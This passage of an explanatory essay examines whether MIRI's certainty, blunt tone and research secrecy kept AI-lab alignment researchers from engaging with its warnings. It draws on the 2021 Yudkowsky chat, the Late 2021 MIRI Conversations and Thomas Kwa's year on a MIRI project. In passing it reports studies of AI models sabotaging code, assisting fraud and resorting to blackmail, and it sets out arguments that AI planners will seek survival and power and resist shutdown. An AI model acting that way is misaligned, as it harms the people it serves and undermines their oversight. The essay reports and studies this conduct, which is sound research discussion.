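# MIRI's manner and certainty, and whether they kept AI lab researchers from engaging

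## MIRI, the lab researchers and the complaint

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leaders believe that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, if built with present methods, would almost certainly kill everyone. The people best placed to act early on this warning work at the companies trying to build such an AI, especially on their safety teams. Most of them do not appear to share MIRI's conclusion, and a number of critics, many of them researchers at or close to those companies, hold MIRI partly responsible for that. They say MIRI made itself easy to ignore because it claims too much certainty, talks down to the people it needs to persuade, and names no research that a convinced reader could do. MIRI's leaders answer that they report their real estimate and that gentler wording does not fit a danger of this size.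 The argument has gone on from 2018 to 2026.

### MIRI and its conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the history on MIRI's website, he realised within about three years that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and he turned the institute towards that problem. His blog posts over the next decade, on reasoning, decision theory and AI, led to LessWrong, the community forum where much of the quarrel over MIRI has since taken place. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mostly on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research, or anybody's, would succeed in time. From 2023 they put much of their effort into addressing the public.

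The other person mentioned repeatedly is Nate Soares, MIRI's president. He was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft before joining the institute, and MIRI's *Nate Soares* page credits him as the main author of its 2015 mathematical research agenda. He and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. *The Problem*, MIRI's briefing for general readers, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's research leadership would put the likelihood at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until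 researchers know how to control it. As a first step, it wants an "off switch", meaning the hardware monitoring, protocols and chain of command that governments would need to shut down the most advanced projects.

### The alignment teams

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ people to do it.

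OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in July 2023, under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of steering systems much smarter than people. It lasted less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that both leaders left in the same week of May 2024 and that the company moved the work into its other research teams. The present Alignment team, in the words of OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, a job advertisement, tries to make systems "reliably follow human intent" and remain controllable as they improve. (A separate "mission alignment" team, which according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* had seven employees at the end, promoted the company's stated mission and did something else entirely.)

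Rohin Shah heads the main group at Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people in every area. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists among the team's projects monitoring a model's written-out reasoning, the company's framework for handling severe risks, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic's researchers publish on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, where a July 2026 article presents four case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and otherwise misbehaving.

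MIRI and the lab researchers both call their subject alignment, but they often mean different things by it. Shah and Farquhar explain that their team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided work on whatever Google's Gemini models needed that year. They have since changed course, and now think today's models are probably similar enough to the future systems that will speed up AI research that progress on today's models will carry over. MIRI disagrees. It argues that many of the problems that matter do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will first meet them when a mistake is fatal. A lab researcher can therefore report real progress on alignment while MIRI says there has been almost none, and both can be describing the work accurately.

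### The three complaints

MIRI's certainty draws criticism even from people who think its basic argument is good. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd calls the institute's model of the risk "highly compelling", but points out that an estimate above 90% sets its leaders apart from almost everyone else who has thought seriously about the matter. Shah has plainly grappled with MIRI's case and reached a much lower estimate. So has Paul Christiano, whom the 80,000 Hours podcast introduces as a co-inventor of RLHF, the technique of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Herd takes the spread of estimates as a sign that the field does not yet understand the core issues well.

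A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). The number means little without its conditions. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if development continues and 5% if governments halt it, and thinks a halt is 30% likely. Their overall figure is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 65%. MIRI's "upward of 90%" is conditional, so a critic who compares it with someone else's overall figure will overstate the disagreement, though there probably is one.

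Critics who call MIRI overconfident are saying that it is badly calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster calls things 90% likely, about nine in ten of them happen. Nobody can check predictions of extinction this way, so critics look for nearer predictions to score, and complain that they find few. One reader of the MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy, the institute's plan for its public work, objected in the comments that its researchers rarely predict anything new that would happen before the catastrophe. A second reader replied that one can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another agreed, but wrote that people who forecast the climate of 2100 nearly always make predictions for 2040 and 2070 as well. In the plan, MIRI responds to the charge of overstatement by saying that it is "simply telling the truth as we know it."

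The complaint about tone is easiest to understand from the position of a lab safety researcher reading *The Problem*. It says that the industry's efforts to align superintelligence have been minimal and have often looked like "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". It also says that anyone trying to organise a serious programme would have to pick out the few real experts from "a sea of people with strong incentives to lie" about how promising their own proposals are. The researcher may well conclude that this description includes him. Before MIRI published its 2024 plan, several people had told its communications manager that the institute should be more diplomatic. The reply was that MIRI had chosen its tone deliberately, would accept losing some opportunities in the short term, and thought that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants.

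A lab researcher whom MIRI persuades may still not know what to work on, because *The Problem* is discouraging about nearly everything the lab teams do. MIRI argues there that RLHF breaks down once people can no longer judge the system's proposals, that the prospects would be grim even with good interpretability tools, and that using unaligned AIs to align stronger ones is unsound. It thinks even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to tell a real solution from a lethal one. MIRI's answer to the complaint is that solving the problem may take several generations of researchers, so the urgent work is to win them the time. Herd thinks this hurts both camps, because people who think alignment is hard but feasible have to contradict MIRI in public, and MIRI has to contradict them, which gives outsiders an excuse to ignore both.

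### Wrong, badly put, or driving people away

People who make these complaints tend to conflate three claims: that MIRI's estimate is wrong, that MIRI presents it badly even if it is right, and that the presentation caused researchers to disengage. None of these claims implies another. MIRI could be wrong and still present its estimate politely. Readers can study a warning closely even if they can't stand its tone, and they can ignore a courteous one.

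Whether MIRI puts its case badly also depends on its audience. Its 2024 plan names policymakers as the main audience, followed by their advisers and the general public. MIRI does not expect to convince a large majority of credentialed AI experts and does not think it has to, though it says it wants technical readers because only they can hold it to a high standard. So from 2024 on, MIRI knowingly accepted the loss of some lab researchers. That loss would have been a failure by MIRI's own standards in the years when it was running workshops and publishing dialogues with other alignment researchers.

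In the causal claim, engagement means reading MIRI's arguments, answering them, testing them or acting on them, whether or not the researcher agrees. Shah, a lab researcher, engaged but agreed only in part. In an 80,000 Hours interview that the host, Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he declined to take on Yudkowsky's case on air. He called it "a very deep worldview" and said that whenever he argued against one part of it, he felt that some other part would shift in reply. He added that he had engaged with it "a decent amount", and that it had persuaded him that misaligned goals are plausible but had never shown him why they are extremely likely. He was worn out by the difficulty of pinning the position down, and nothing in his answer concerns rudeness.

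Blaming MIRI's manner for disengagement means claiming that the same researchers would have read, answered, tested or done more if the same conclusion had been put to them differently. Testimony like Shah's is the most direct evidence on this, but it is biased because anyone who explains publicly why MIRI put him off has engaged with MIRI at least a little. Researchers who stopped reading and went back to work have left no account of why.

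Surveys can reach those silent people if they ask what respondents have read as well as what they believe, since people cannot be offended by writing they have never seen. A member of OpenAI's Alignment team says in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that most OpenAI researchers are not on LessWrong. If that is right, MIRI's tone cannot have repelled many of them directly, though they may have known of it by reputation.

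Researchers' actions are harder to fake than their statements, but they are also ambiguous. Anthropic's case studies examine models that sabotage and deceive, the sort of behaviour MIRI has long warned about. The team may have studied this behaviour because of MIRI or simply because the models were doing it. Google DeepMind has moved away from methods meant for superintelligence, but this doesn't seem to be a reaction to anyone's manner, since Shah and Farquhar give technical reasons for it.

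The remaining test is to compare how researchers respond to blunt warnings and to milder ones. Bluntness seems to be at fault if they ignore only the blunt warnings, but not if they ignore both kinds. There are many polite warnings to compare. Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three most cited living scientists in AI by MIRI's count, all signed the one-sentence CAIS Statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls wondering in 2023 how to alert people to the significance of machines smarter than themselves, and he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Some people at the labs prefer demonstrations. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the point of an experiment in which a model resorted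 to blackmail was to have results "visceral enough to land with people".

But nearly all of these differ from MIRI's message in substance as well as tone. Signing the CAIS Statement, for example, doesn't commit anyone to a specific probability or a ban. A fair test would keep MIRI's probability estimate and its demand for a ban and change only the tone, but few natural experiments do this.

### Other reasons for not listening

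The simplest alternative explanation is that researchers considered MIRI's arguments and disagreed. Shah's account fits this, as does a comment on MIRI's 2024 plan from a reader who put the risk below 20% and found the main arguments very weak. A kinder presentation would have changed the mood and perhaps the length of the exchange with people like these, but it would not obviously have changed what they worked on.

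Lab researchers may also have dismissed MIRI because its leaders lacked standing in their field. Yudkowsky made his name as an essayist and Soares as the author of a mathematical agenda, and neither came up through machine learning, the discipline of nearly everyone at the labs. One commenter under the same plan said Yudkowsky had expected a small group to build general AI "in a basement", mocked the neural-network approach that succeeded, and played down the importance of computing power. A researcher who believes that has little reason to read on, whatever the tone. Hinton's case partly tests this explanation. He won his reputation in neural networks, and MIRI quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%. Researchers who take such a strong warning seriously from him but dismiss MIRI's may be responding to who is giving it, although 50%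 is still well below 90% and giving that estimate is not the same as calling for a ban.

Finally, lab researchers have an interest in the work continuing. Accepting MIRI's conclusion would give most of them a reason to resign, and they would lose salary, colleagues and influence if they did. Speaking up without resigning may also be risky. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports on three members of OpenAI's safety and alignment teams who say the company dismissed them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and if they are right, silence from inside a lab is poor evidence of indifference. Some people do accept these losses. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety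 had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had argued for more resources from inside the company, as the head of a team, and did not lack standing as MIRI did.

Self-interest also makes it harder to interpret what researchers say about MIRI's tone. A researcher with other reasons to ignore MIRI's arguments can sincerely blame its arrogance, when the arrogance only made the arguments more comfortable to ignore. One way to check is to look at how the same researcher responded to polite versions of those arguments.

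## Withheld research and the question of what to work on, 2018 to 2023

The complaint that MIRI names no research worth doing can be checked against the public record, which includes most of its research proposals and most of its refusals to offer any. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Three years later a researcher asked Yudkowsky what people in the field should work on, and he first answered, "I don't know."

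### The non-disclosure policy

Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep its results private unless staff explicitly chose to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

The policy mainly affected a programme that MIRI had begun the year before. The institute's older work, called agent foundations, is mathematics about idealised reasoners. One result, logical induction, describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. MIRI kept publishing work of this kind. The new programme involved writing software, and its most ambitious part was an attempt to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct.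 Soares described these themes but withheld the technical details.

One of his reasons was speed, since explaining half-formed ideas takes time. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from them. He compared MIRI's ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in private, where they did not have to consider whether an idea was dangerous before voicing it.

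The danger was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory also helps people think clearly, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which example its own results would resemble, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

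Soares expected MIRI to lose recruits, donations and scientific feedback because of the policy. Outside researchers, including those at AI labs, would also miss useful insights, but he wrote that this did not worry him much for the time being. MIRI aimed to make progress on the problem itself, and he said outright that it was not trying to make the machine-learning field take the danger more seriously.

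There is little sign that the secrecy itself gave offence. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought it useful that an AI research organisation had taken this step, if only to show others the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Rob Bensinger shared the announcement on LessWrong for MIRI in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), and a reader, Ben Pace, replied that the decision seemed "quite sensible" to him as a way of keeping focus.

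In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches. So the labs had probably not missed a working method, and researchers who trained neural networks might have had little use for an attempt to do without them. But they also had no chance to learn from the failure. A published account of what MIRI tried, and where it broke down, would have been useful to anyone considering something similar.

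### The September 2021 chat

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests in a private chat room. The guests were anonymous by default so that they would say what they thought, and an edited transcript came out later. One guest asked how, if he were dictator, he would reallocate the researchers who were present or within the group's influence.

After "I don't know", Yudkowsky said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. People could hope for a miracle, meaning some fact in humanity's favour that he did not expect, given his own model of AI. Since nobody could say what the miracle would be, the way to prepare for it was to do as well as possible on the course he did expect, which he called trying "to die with more dignity". A field that had done good work would be better placed to use any luck that came.

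Another guest said he would love more direction on where to focus. Yudkowsky asked what he was supposed to tell other people about alignment research when he was not sure what to try himself. Someone suggested that he might at least foresee dead ends that others did not, and he agreed that he foresaw a lot of them.

He gave no list, but he explained what was wrong with several ideas the guests proposed. One guest suggested using AI only on well-specified tasks, with people approving each action only after they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky replied that an AI whose outputs people can check this way is too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one a year or two later. An AI strong enough to prevent that would produce things like DNA sequences for new proteins, whose effects people can't reliably judge. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who let Yudkowsky use his name,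 wanted mathematical proofs that a system would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. One can prove how large the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic may become, but that doesn't show what the system is trying to do in the outside world. A researcher could have learned from either reply or argued with it.

Yudkowsky also praised some people, though he usually qualified it. He said Paul Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas and that they were "all wrong", but that ten more people like him might get somewhere. He expected Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, to get "far too little done far too late", but considered him exceptional because his work was on a path to something important. He thought Stuart Armstrong had done good work on the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI that lets people switch it off and does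 not manipulate their decision. He also credited people who had worked at MIRI with some useful notions, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better actions available instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Beyond these he saw "a vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He blamed research incentives, which he said lead people to choose projects they know will end in a publishable paper.

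His most specific requests were about how labs organised themselves. He had a few ideas, which he called stupid, that he might test in machine learning, but he wanted to test them with trustworthy people on a project that would never publish. He suggested that Anthropic might let him work with five particular employees, walled off from the rest of the company. He also wanted DeepMind to set up internal partitions whose members could keep discoveries to themselves and still be promoted. He thought publishing shortened the time left before somebody built a general AI. One of the guests thought this kind of arrangement sounded feasible at DeepMind, OpenAI or a new organisation.

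### Adam Shimi's objection

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi objected angrily in the comments on the transcript. As he read it, Yudkowsky had called everyone in the field a faker except for about three people, and had said those three were wrong anyway. Shimi thought this was false, and useless even to someone willing to listen, because it did not tell researchers what faults Yudkowsky saw in their approaches, so they could not fix them. He also thought newcomers would conclude that nobody was doing valuable work. He had mentored three people who believed they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute, an idea he traced to MIRI's older research.

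Shimi also thought that MIRI's contempt for experiments had probably been a big factor in people not taking alignment seriously and not wanting to work on it. Going by what machine-learning people had told him, he wrote that anyone who raised alignment with them had to distance themselves from that contempt. His account is second-hand and gives no names or numbers, but it does concern the people who never joined the argument.

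Bensinger answered for MIRI. Yudkowsky had made a milder claim than the one Shimi attacked. He had written that the work seemed to him "mostly" fake, pointless or predictable, and he thought MIRI's own work also fell short. Bensinger wanted people to be free to say that their field was in a bad state. He also denied that MIRI despised experiments, noting that it had spent the previous four years mainly on experimental work.

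That was true, but MIRI had kept the experiments secret. Another commenter said Bensinger did not appreciate how the institute looked from outside. Its public work was nearly all decision theory and logic, and the commenter knew only that the private programme had involved Haskell programmers. The non-disclosure policy had hidden the best evidence against one of the main charges about MIRI's attitude. In this case the policy probably did contribute to MIRI's reputation, though nobody seems to have minded when MIRI announced it.

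Shimi's views then shifted. He asked readers to put "I feel like" in front of his harsher judgements, and said he had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other people's research was worthless and insincere, when the claim was that it did not bring a solution much closer. He was glad of the argument because it made him ask how the field's work would lead to success, whereas before he had asked only whether it was making progress. He added that he found the way Bensinger and another commenter put this question much less off-putting than Yudkowsky's.

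This is unusually close to a fair test of tone, because within days Shimi heard much the same criticism bluntly and then more gently, and only the gentler version got him to consider it. It is still a single case. Shimi said he was near burnout when he wrote, Bensinger clarified the criticism as well as softening it, and the conversation might not have happened without the blunt version.

Far down the comments in the same thread, Yudkowsky explained how he would choose experiments, which was advice a lab researcher could have used. One commenter had given an example of a result he thought was informative, which was whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data. Machine-learning researchers had disagreed about it beforehand, and he had guessed wrong himself. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer would have told him anything about alignment, because a general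 AI will by definition be good at carrying its abilities into new situations, and he feared that its alignment would carry over less well. He was more interested in a project at Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, which was training a model to avoid violence in its writing. Researchers could then test the model on unfamiliar cases to find out what it had really learned in place of "nonviolence". He wanted experiments whose results he could not predict and which bore on the difference between what people train for and what they get.

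### Thomas Kwa's year with MIRI

Thomas Kwa got much closer to MIRI than any lab researcher did. He worked on a MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023, at first with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and described it in a dialogue with two LessWrong users, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares mentored the team loosely, talking with them about four hours a day, one week in six. They began by studying what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the prediction that at some point an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment does.

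By Kwa's account, Soares would not tell the team most of his object-level models, meaning his detailed ideas about how minds and AI systems work, because they were too close to insights that would make AI more capable. Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but he thought that a good team could do without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. The team needed his approval to share anything he did tell them outside the group. Because the project was meant to teach them his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which of their ideas were free of it, which discouraged them from sharing anything. When they eventually spoke to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

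Kwa also asked Soares what he could usefully do outside the main project, and they came up with two ideas. One was to solve Winograd schemas, sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to, with a system whose workings people can inspect. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style from one piece of content to another. Kwa worked on these on and off for months and made little progress. He then learned that Soares had never been excited about them and had only meant that they might not be totally useless.

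Soares remembered it differently. He had been reluctant to spend much time on mentoring, and Hebbar had talked him into a limited arrangement that neither of them liked much. He recalled that Kwa repeatedly asked how to learn abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares said he had replied that he would be running such experiments himself if he could see a way to solve alignment with them.

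Kwa's teammates were less unhappy. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and he found the secrecy reasonable. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and thought poor communication had slowed it by about half. He found Kwa's wish for concrete problems odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was much of the skill they had come to learn. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction that he credited to Soares's mentorship. Barnett had come to understand MIRI's picture of the problem much better, but thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

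In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa roughly estimated the risk of sharing the team's ideas. He gave a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful. Assuming it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading through the field if the team was careful, and 50% if they talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk of spreading useful ideas was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without. Earlier, when he was more confident in the methods, he would have put the chance that they were useful at 45%, which triples both figures. An inexperienced team could do more harm than good at those odds, because its ideas might leak whether or not it achieved anything.

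Soares replied that he had only thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI, and that most ideas don't work. He also said that the agreement required the team to follow Hebbar's judgement about confidentiality, not his, and that he had tried to tell them this several times. Kwa acknowledged that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases and that the team had usually preferred to ask him, so some of the secrecy evidently came from the team's own caution.

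Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and that the project team learned to voice less disagreement as a result. But Kwa said he went part-time in March 2023 because the project produced too few concrete problems to work on. When the project ended, he looked for work in interpretability and in control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, because both were producing good results. He said he felt little resentment towards Soares.

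### What a lab researcher could have worked on

MIRI published more for other people to do than the complaint suggests:

- Its agent foundations agenda of 2014 set out open mathematical problems. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced *Embedded Agency*, a fuller treatment of how a system can reason about a world that contains it, alongside the news of the non-disclosure policy.
- Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI in 2020. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* picks out two new mathematical frameworks from the same year, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism.
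- The Visible Thoughts Project collected stories annotated with the thinking behind them, as material for training language models to show their reasoning.
- Yudkowsky named the shutdown problem as unsolved, and spoke well of Olah's interpretability work and Redwood's experiments.
- In 2022 Bensinger asked for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, and recommended long shots that would really help if they succeeded. He said MIRI would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had a shred of hope in them.

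How useful this was depended on the researcher. Someone doing interpretability at Anthropic could take it as lukewarm encouragement. A research manager at DeepMind could have set up the closed team Yudkowsky wanted. A mathematician had plenty to choose from, but the labs mostly employed people who train and test neural networks. Soares had written in 2018 that theories like logical induction had no practical relevance for them and were not meant to have any. Those people could have looked for work like Redwood's or tried to think of a long shot, but MIRI had very little to offer those who wanted to know which experiment to run next. MIRI seldom named work that suited these people and that its own leaders expected to matter.

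### Whether a pessimist owes others an agenda

MIRI's simplest defence is that it knew of no direction likely to work. If Yudkowsky believed that, "I don't know" was the right answer to the guest's question. His criticism of other approaches could be correct even if he had no better one to offer.

Shimi's better argument was that researchers who work on aligning systems built with roughly current methods routinely explain how they expect their work to help, so anyone who declares it all hopeless should explain why it will not. Yudkowsky did this for the proposals he heard in the chat, but not for the "desert", where he identified no particular paper or mistake. One commenter defended him by pointing to the Sequences, his long series of essays setting out the thinking behind such judgements. The commenter conceded that they contain no specific critique of this research, and guessed, with low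 confidence, that more than half the people at the labs and institutes doing it had not read them.

MIRI can also argue that naming a direction it does not believe in would mislead people. Kwa's experience supports this, since he spent months on two ideas that Soares had agreed to but did not believe in. The compromise was a poor one for both men, and Kwa could have used the time for something else if Soares had refused or had said at the start how little he expected.

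The argument that some ideas are too dangerous to share is harder to judge, because MIRI cannot give its evidence without revealing the ideas. Kwa's numbers suggest that a careful person could take the risk seriously and still think Kwa's team had shared too little. But the argument can excuse MIRI only for withholding its own insights. It is a much weaker excuse for leaving criticism of other people's published work unexplained, and Shimi had asked for that criticism.

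## Direct arguments with MIRI, 2021 to 2023

In the same autumn that Shimi complained that MIRI didn't explain its judgements, Yudkowsky spent many hours explaining his to people who disagreed with him. MIRI published logs of these discussions as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Two of those people worked at AI labs, so readers can see from the logs what lab researchers gained from long discussions with MIRI.

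### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

The conversations took place on Discord, with Soares as moderator. Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky began them on 5 September 2021 by discussing how hard alignment is. Ngo was at OpenAI by the time the logs came out, and Rohin Shah was at DeepMind. The other main participants worked outside the labs. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Ajeya Cotra was at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and Carl Shulman was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who donates to AI safety, also took part.

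MIRI corrected typos and a few confusing sentences but otherwise barely edited the conversations. LessWrong's index, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists fourteen posts in three parts, a couple of them essays, followed by an open discussion. The log with Shah alone is about 25,000 words long, and someone with a full-time job at a lab would have needed a lot of patience to read the whole series. The participants had no fixed procedure. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a follow-up chat, Yudkowsky said that everyone had been "winging it" and that this had worked "as well as you have seen it working!" MIRI closed the series in March 2022 with a public question session, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), in which Ngo and Shah took part in a personal capacity.

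### Ngo asks for the underlying model

Ngo was disputing an argument that Shah and Yudkowsky later went through line by line in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. It assumes that developers will keep improving AI until somebody has a system that could destroy the world, or could stop everyone else from destroying it. Either would take plans with enormous effects, which work only if the planner forecasts what will happen, looks for obstacles and finds ways round them. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning consequentialism. Developers select whichever systems do the most impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that reason this way, but the selection does not determine which goals the plans serve. Most goals give a planner reasons to survive and gain power. The conclusion is that catastrophe is the default outcome and that no proposed remedy seems to prevent it.

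Ngo agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he doubted how much anyone could learn from the idea of consequentialism about the AI systems that would come first. In a discussion with Yudkowsky on 14 September, Ngo compared it with one of Yudkowsky's older ideas, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses the gain to do so again. Powerful AI had arrived through deep learning and large amounts of computing power, without self-improvement of that kind. Ngo thought consequentialism might likewise turn out to be a sound idea that mattered less than something nobody had considered.

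Yudkowsky conceded that he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to advance and missed a more boring one that came first, and that he could plausibly be wrong about other things in a similar way. But he said self-improvement had been his account of what would happen after AI reached the human level, not of how it would get there, and he still believed that account. He also thought it was reasonable to expect a surprise, but not to expect one that happened to save everybody.

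Ngo replied that an argument like Yudkowsky's has a hidden premise that nothing else will come along and make the central idea much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such premises aloud. He thought he had already allowed for this one when he told people to prepare for a miracle. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with negligible probability and had not realised this was practical advice. He asked how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that a miracle would save humanity. Yudkowsky did not want to give a number, but when pressed he said it was below 10%, largely because he thought humanity was too badly prepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident" about how much they disagreed, at least about how AI systems would think.

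They had cleared up two misunderstandings in about forty minutes, but progress slowed when Ngo asked about the underlying theory. He wanted to know what a human's utility function, the quantity that an ideal planner tries to maximise, is defined over. Yudkowsky answered that to grasp the concept as he did, Ngo would need "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One might be to take an agent whose choices supposedly do not maximise anything and work out how to drain it of money, a few dozen times over. (The textbook case is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He will pay a little for each swap and end up back where he started with less money.) Yudkowsky added that he would see where the exercises led and change his mind without doing them, an ability he found "dramatically missing from many non-Eliezers".

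Half an hour later he was gloomier. It seemed to him that most people in effective altruism, the charitable movement many of the participants belonged to, had never found a deep regularity and applied it to cases where it wasn't obvious. If he described consequentialism more simply, as "navigating a path through time", it lost some of its technical content. Listeners also took him for the sort of person who blames capitalism for everything. Much of his knowledge came from using deep regularities, so trying to convey its real source felt "doomed".

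Ngo therefore asked for indirect evidence. If Yudkowsky could not convey the concept, he could perhaps point to something impressive it had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the existence of Neptune, he said, but nobody distrusts probability theory for lacking a prediction like that. For that sort of idea, he thought the right question was how we know that some real thing comes close to fitting it. Ngo said he first had to know whether the idea made sense, because "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". He compared his position to hearing the investor George Soros say that some event confirmed Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Ngo thought too loosely defined to predict anything reliably. Advance predictions would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor.

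Yudkowsky's point about probability theory is good, but it does not answer the request. Anyone can look up the axioms of probability and see how to apply them to dice. The mathematics of utility is also in textbooks, but Ngo lacked a way to tell when a trained neural network fits it, and how closely.

In a later session, Ngo asked how they should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to explain his model of what separates humans from chimpanzees. This time Yudkowsky gave a reason much like the one behind the non-disclosure policy. He said that stating his theory of how general AI works would be a disservice to the world if the theory was true, and that he should not rest an argument on it if it was false. He hoped instead to show that learning any details at all would move Ngo's views in a predictable direction. Ngo answered that he had studied the details of human evolution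 and moved the other way. He had come to think that a sudden cultural shift explained part of humanity's rise and would not be repeated in the training of AI. Soares said that Ngo was asking Yudkowsky to clarify the claim or withdraw it. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then looked for a test whose result they would predict differently. Ngo expected AI to do scientific research better than an unintelligent person well before it became fully general. Yudkowsky suspected that systems trained by the methods of the time would get stuck below that level if they lacked much general intelligence. Ngo suggested giving someone at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then quizzing that person and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, on basic questions such as what happens to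 inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He thought a fair contest would have the person read perhaps a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing convincing ones.

Ngo tried a harder case, a future model that could hold its own against an economics professor by using arguments it had read. Yudkowsky said a model could do that and still be unable to do science. He also had little faith in academic review, so even a model that produced well-reviewed papers would not clearly count against his view. Ngo said this was not unreasonable but made it harder to find a test. He then said he did not know where to take the conversation, and they stopped for half an hour. Soares thought the open question was how useful shallow systems would become before anything dangerous happened. He also thought Ngo had learned a couple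 of things about Yudkowsky's model.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he lacked a certain kind of experience and was applying standards he had been raised with. Ngo objected to the second remark, asking Yudkowsky to assume he was "at least making a more interesting error than that", but he kept asking questions. They got stuck, and would have even if Yudkowsky had been more tactful, because Yudkowsky believed part of his model could be learned only through practice and another part was too dangerous to publish. His predictions were also compatible with most of what AI might do in the next few years.

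### Shah's summary

Shah edited the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research for others in the field. On 6 November 2021 he emailed his draft summary of the debate to Ngo and Yudkowsky and asked whether he had misrepresented them.

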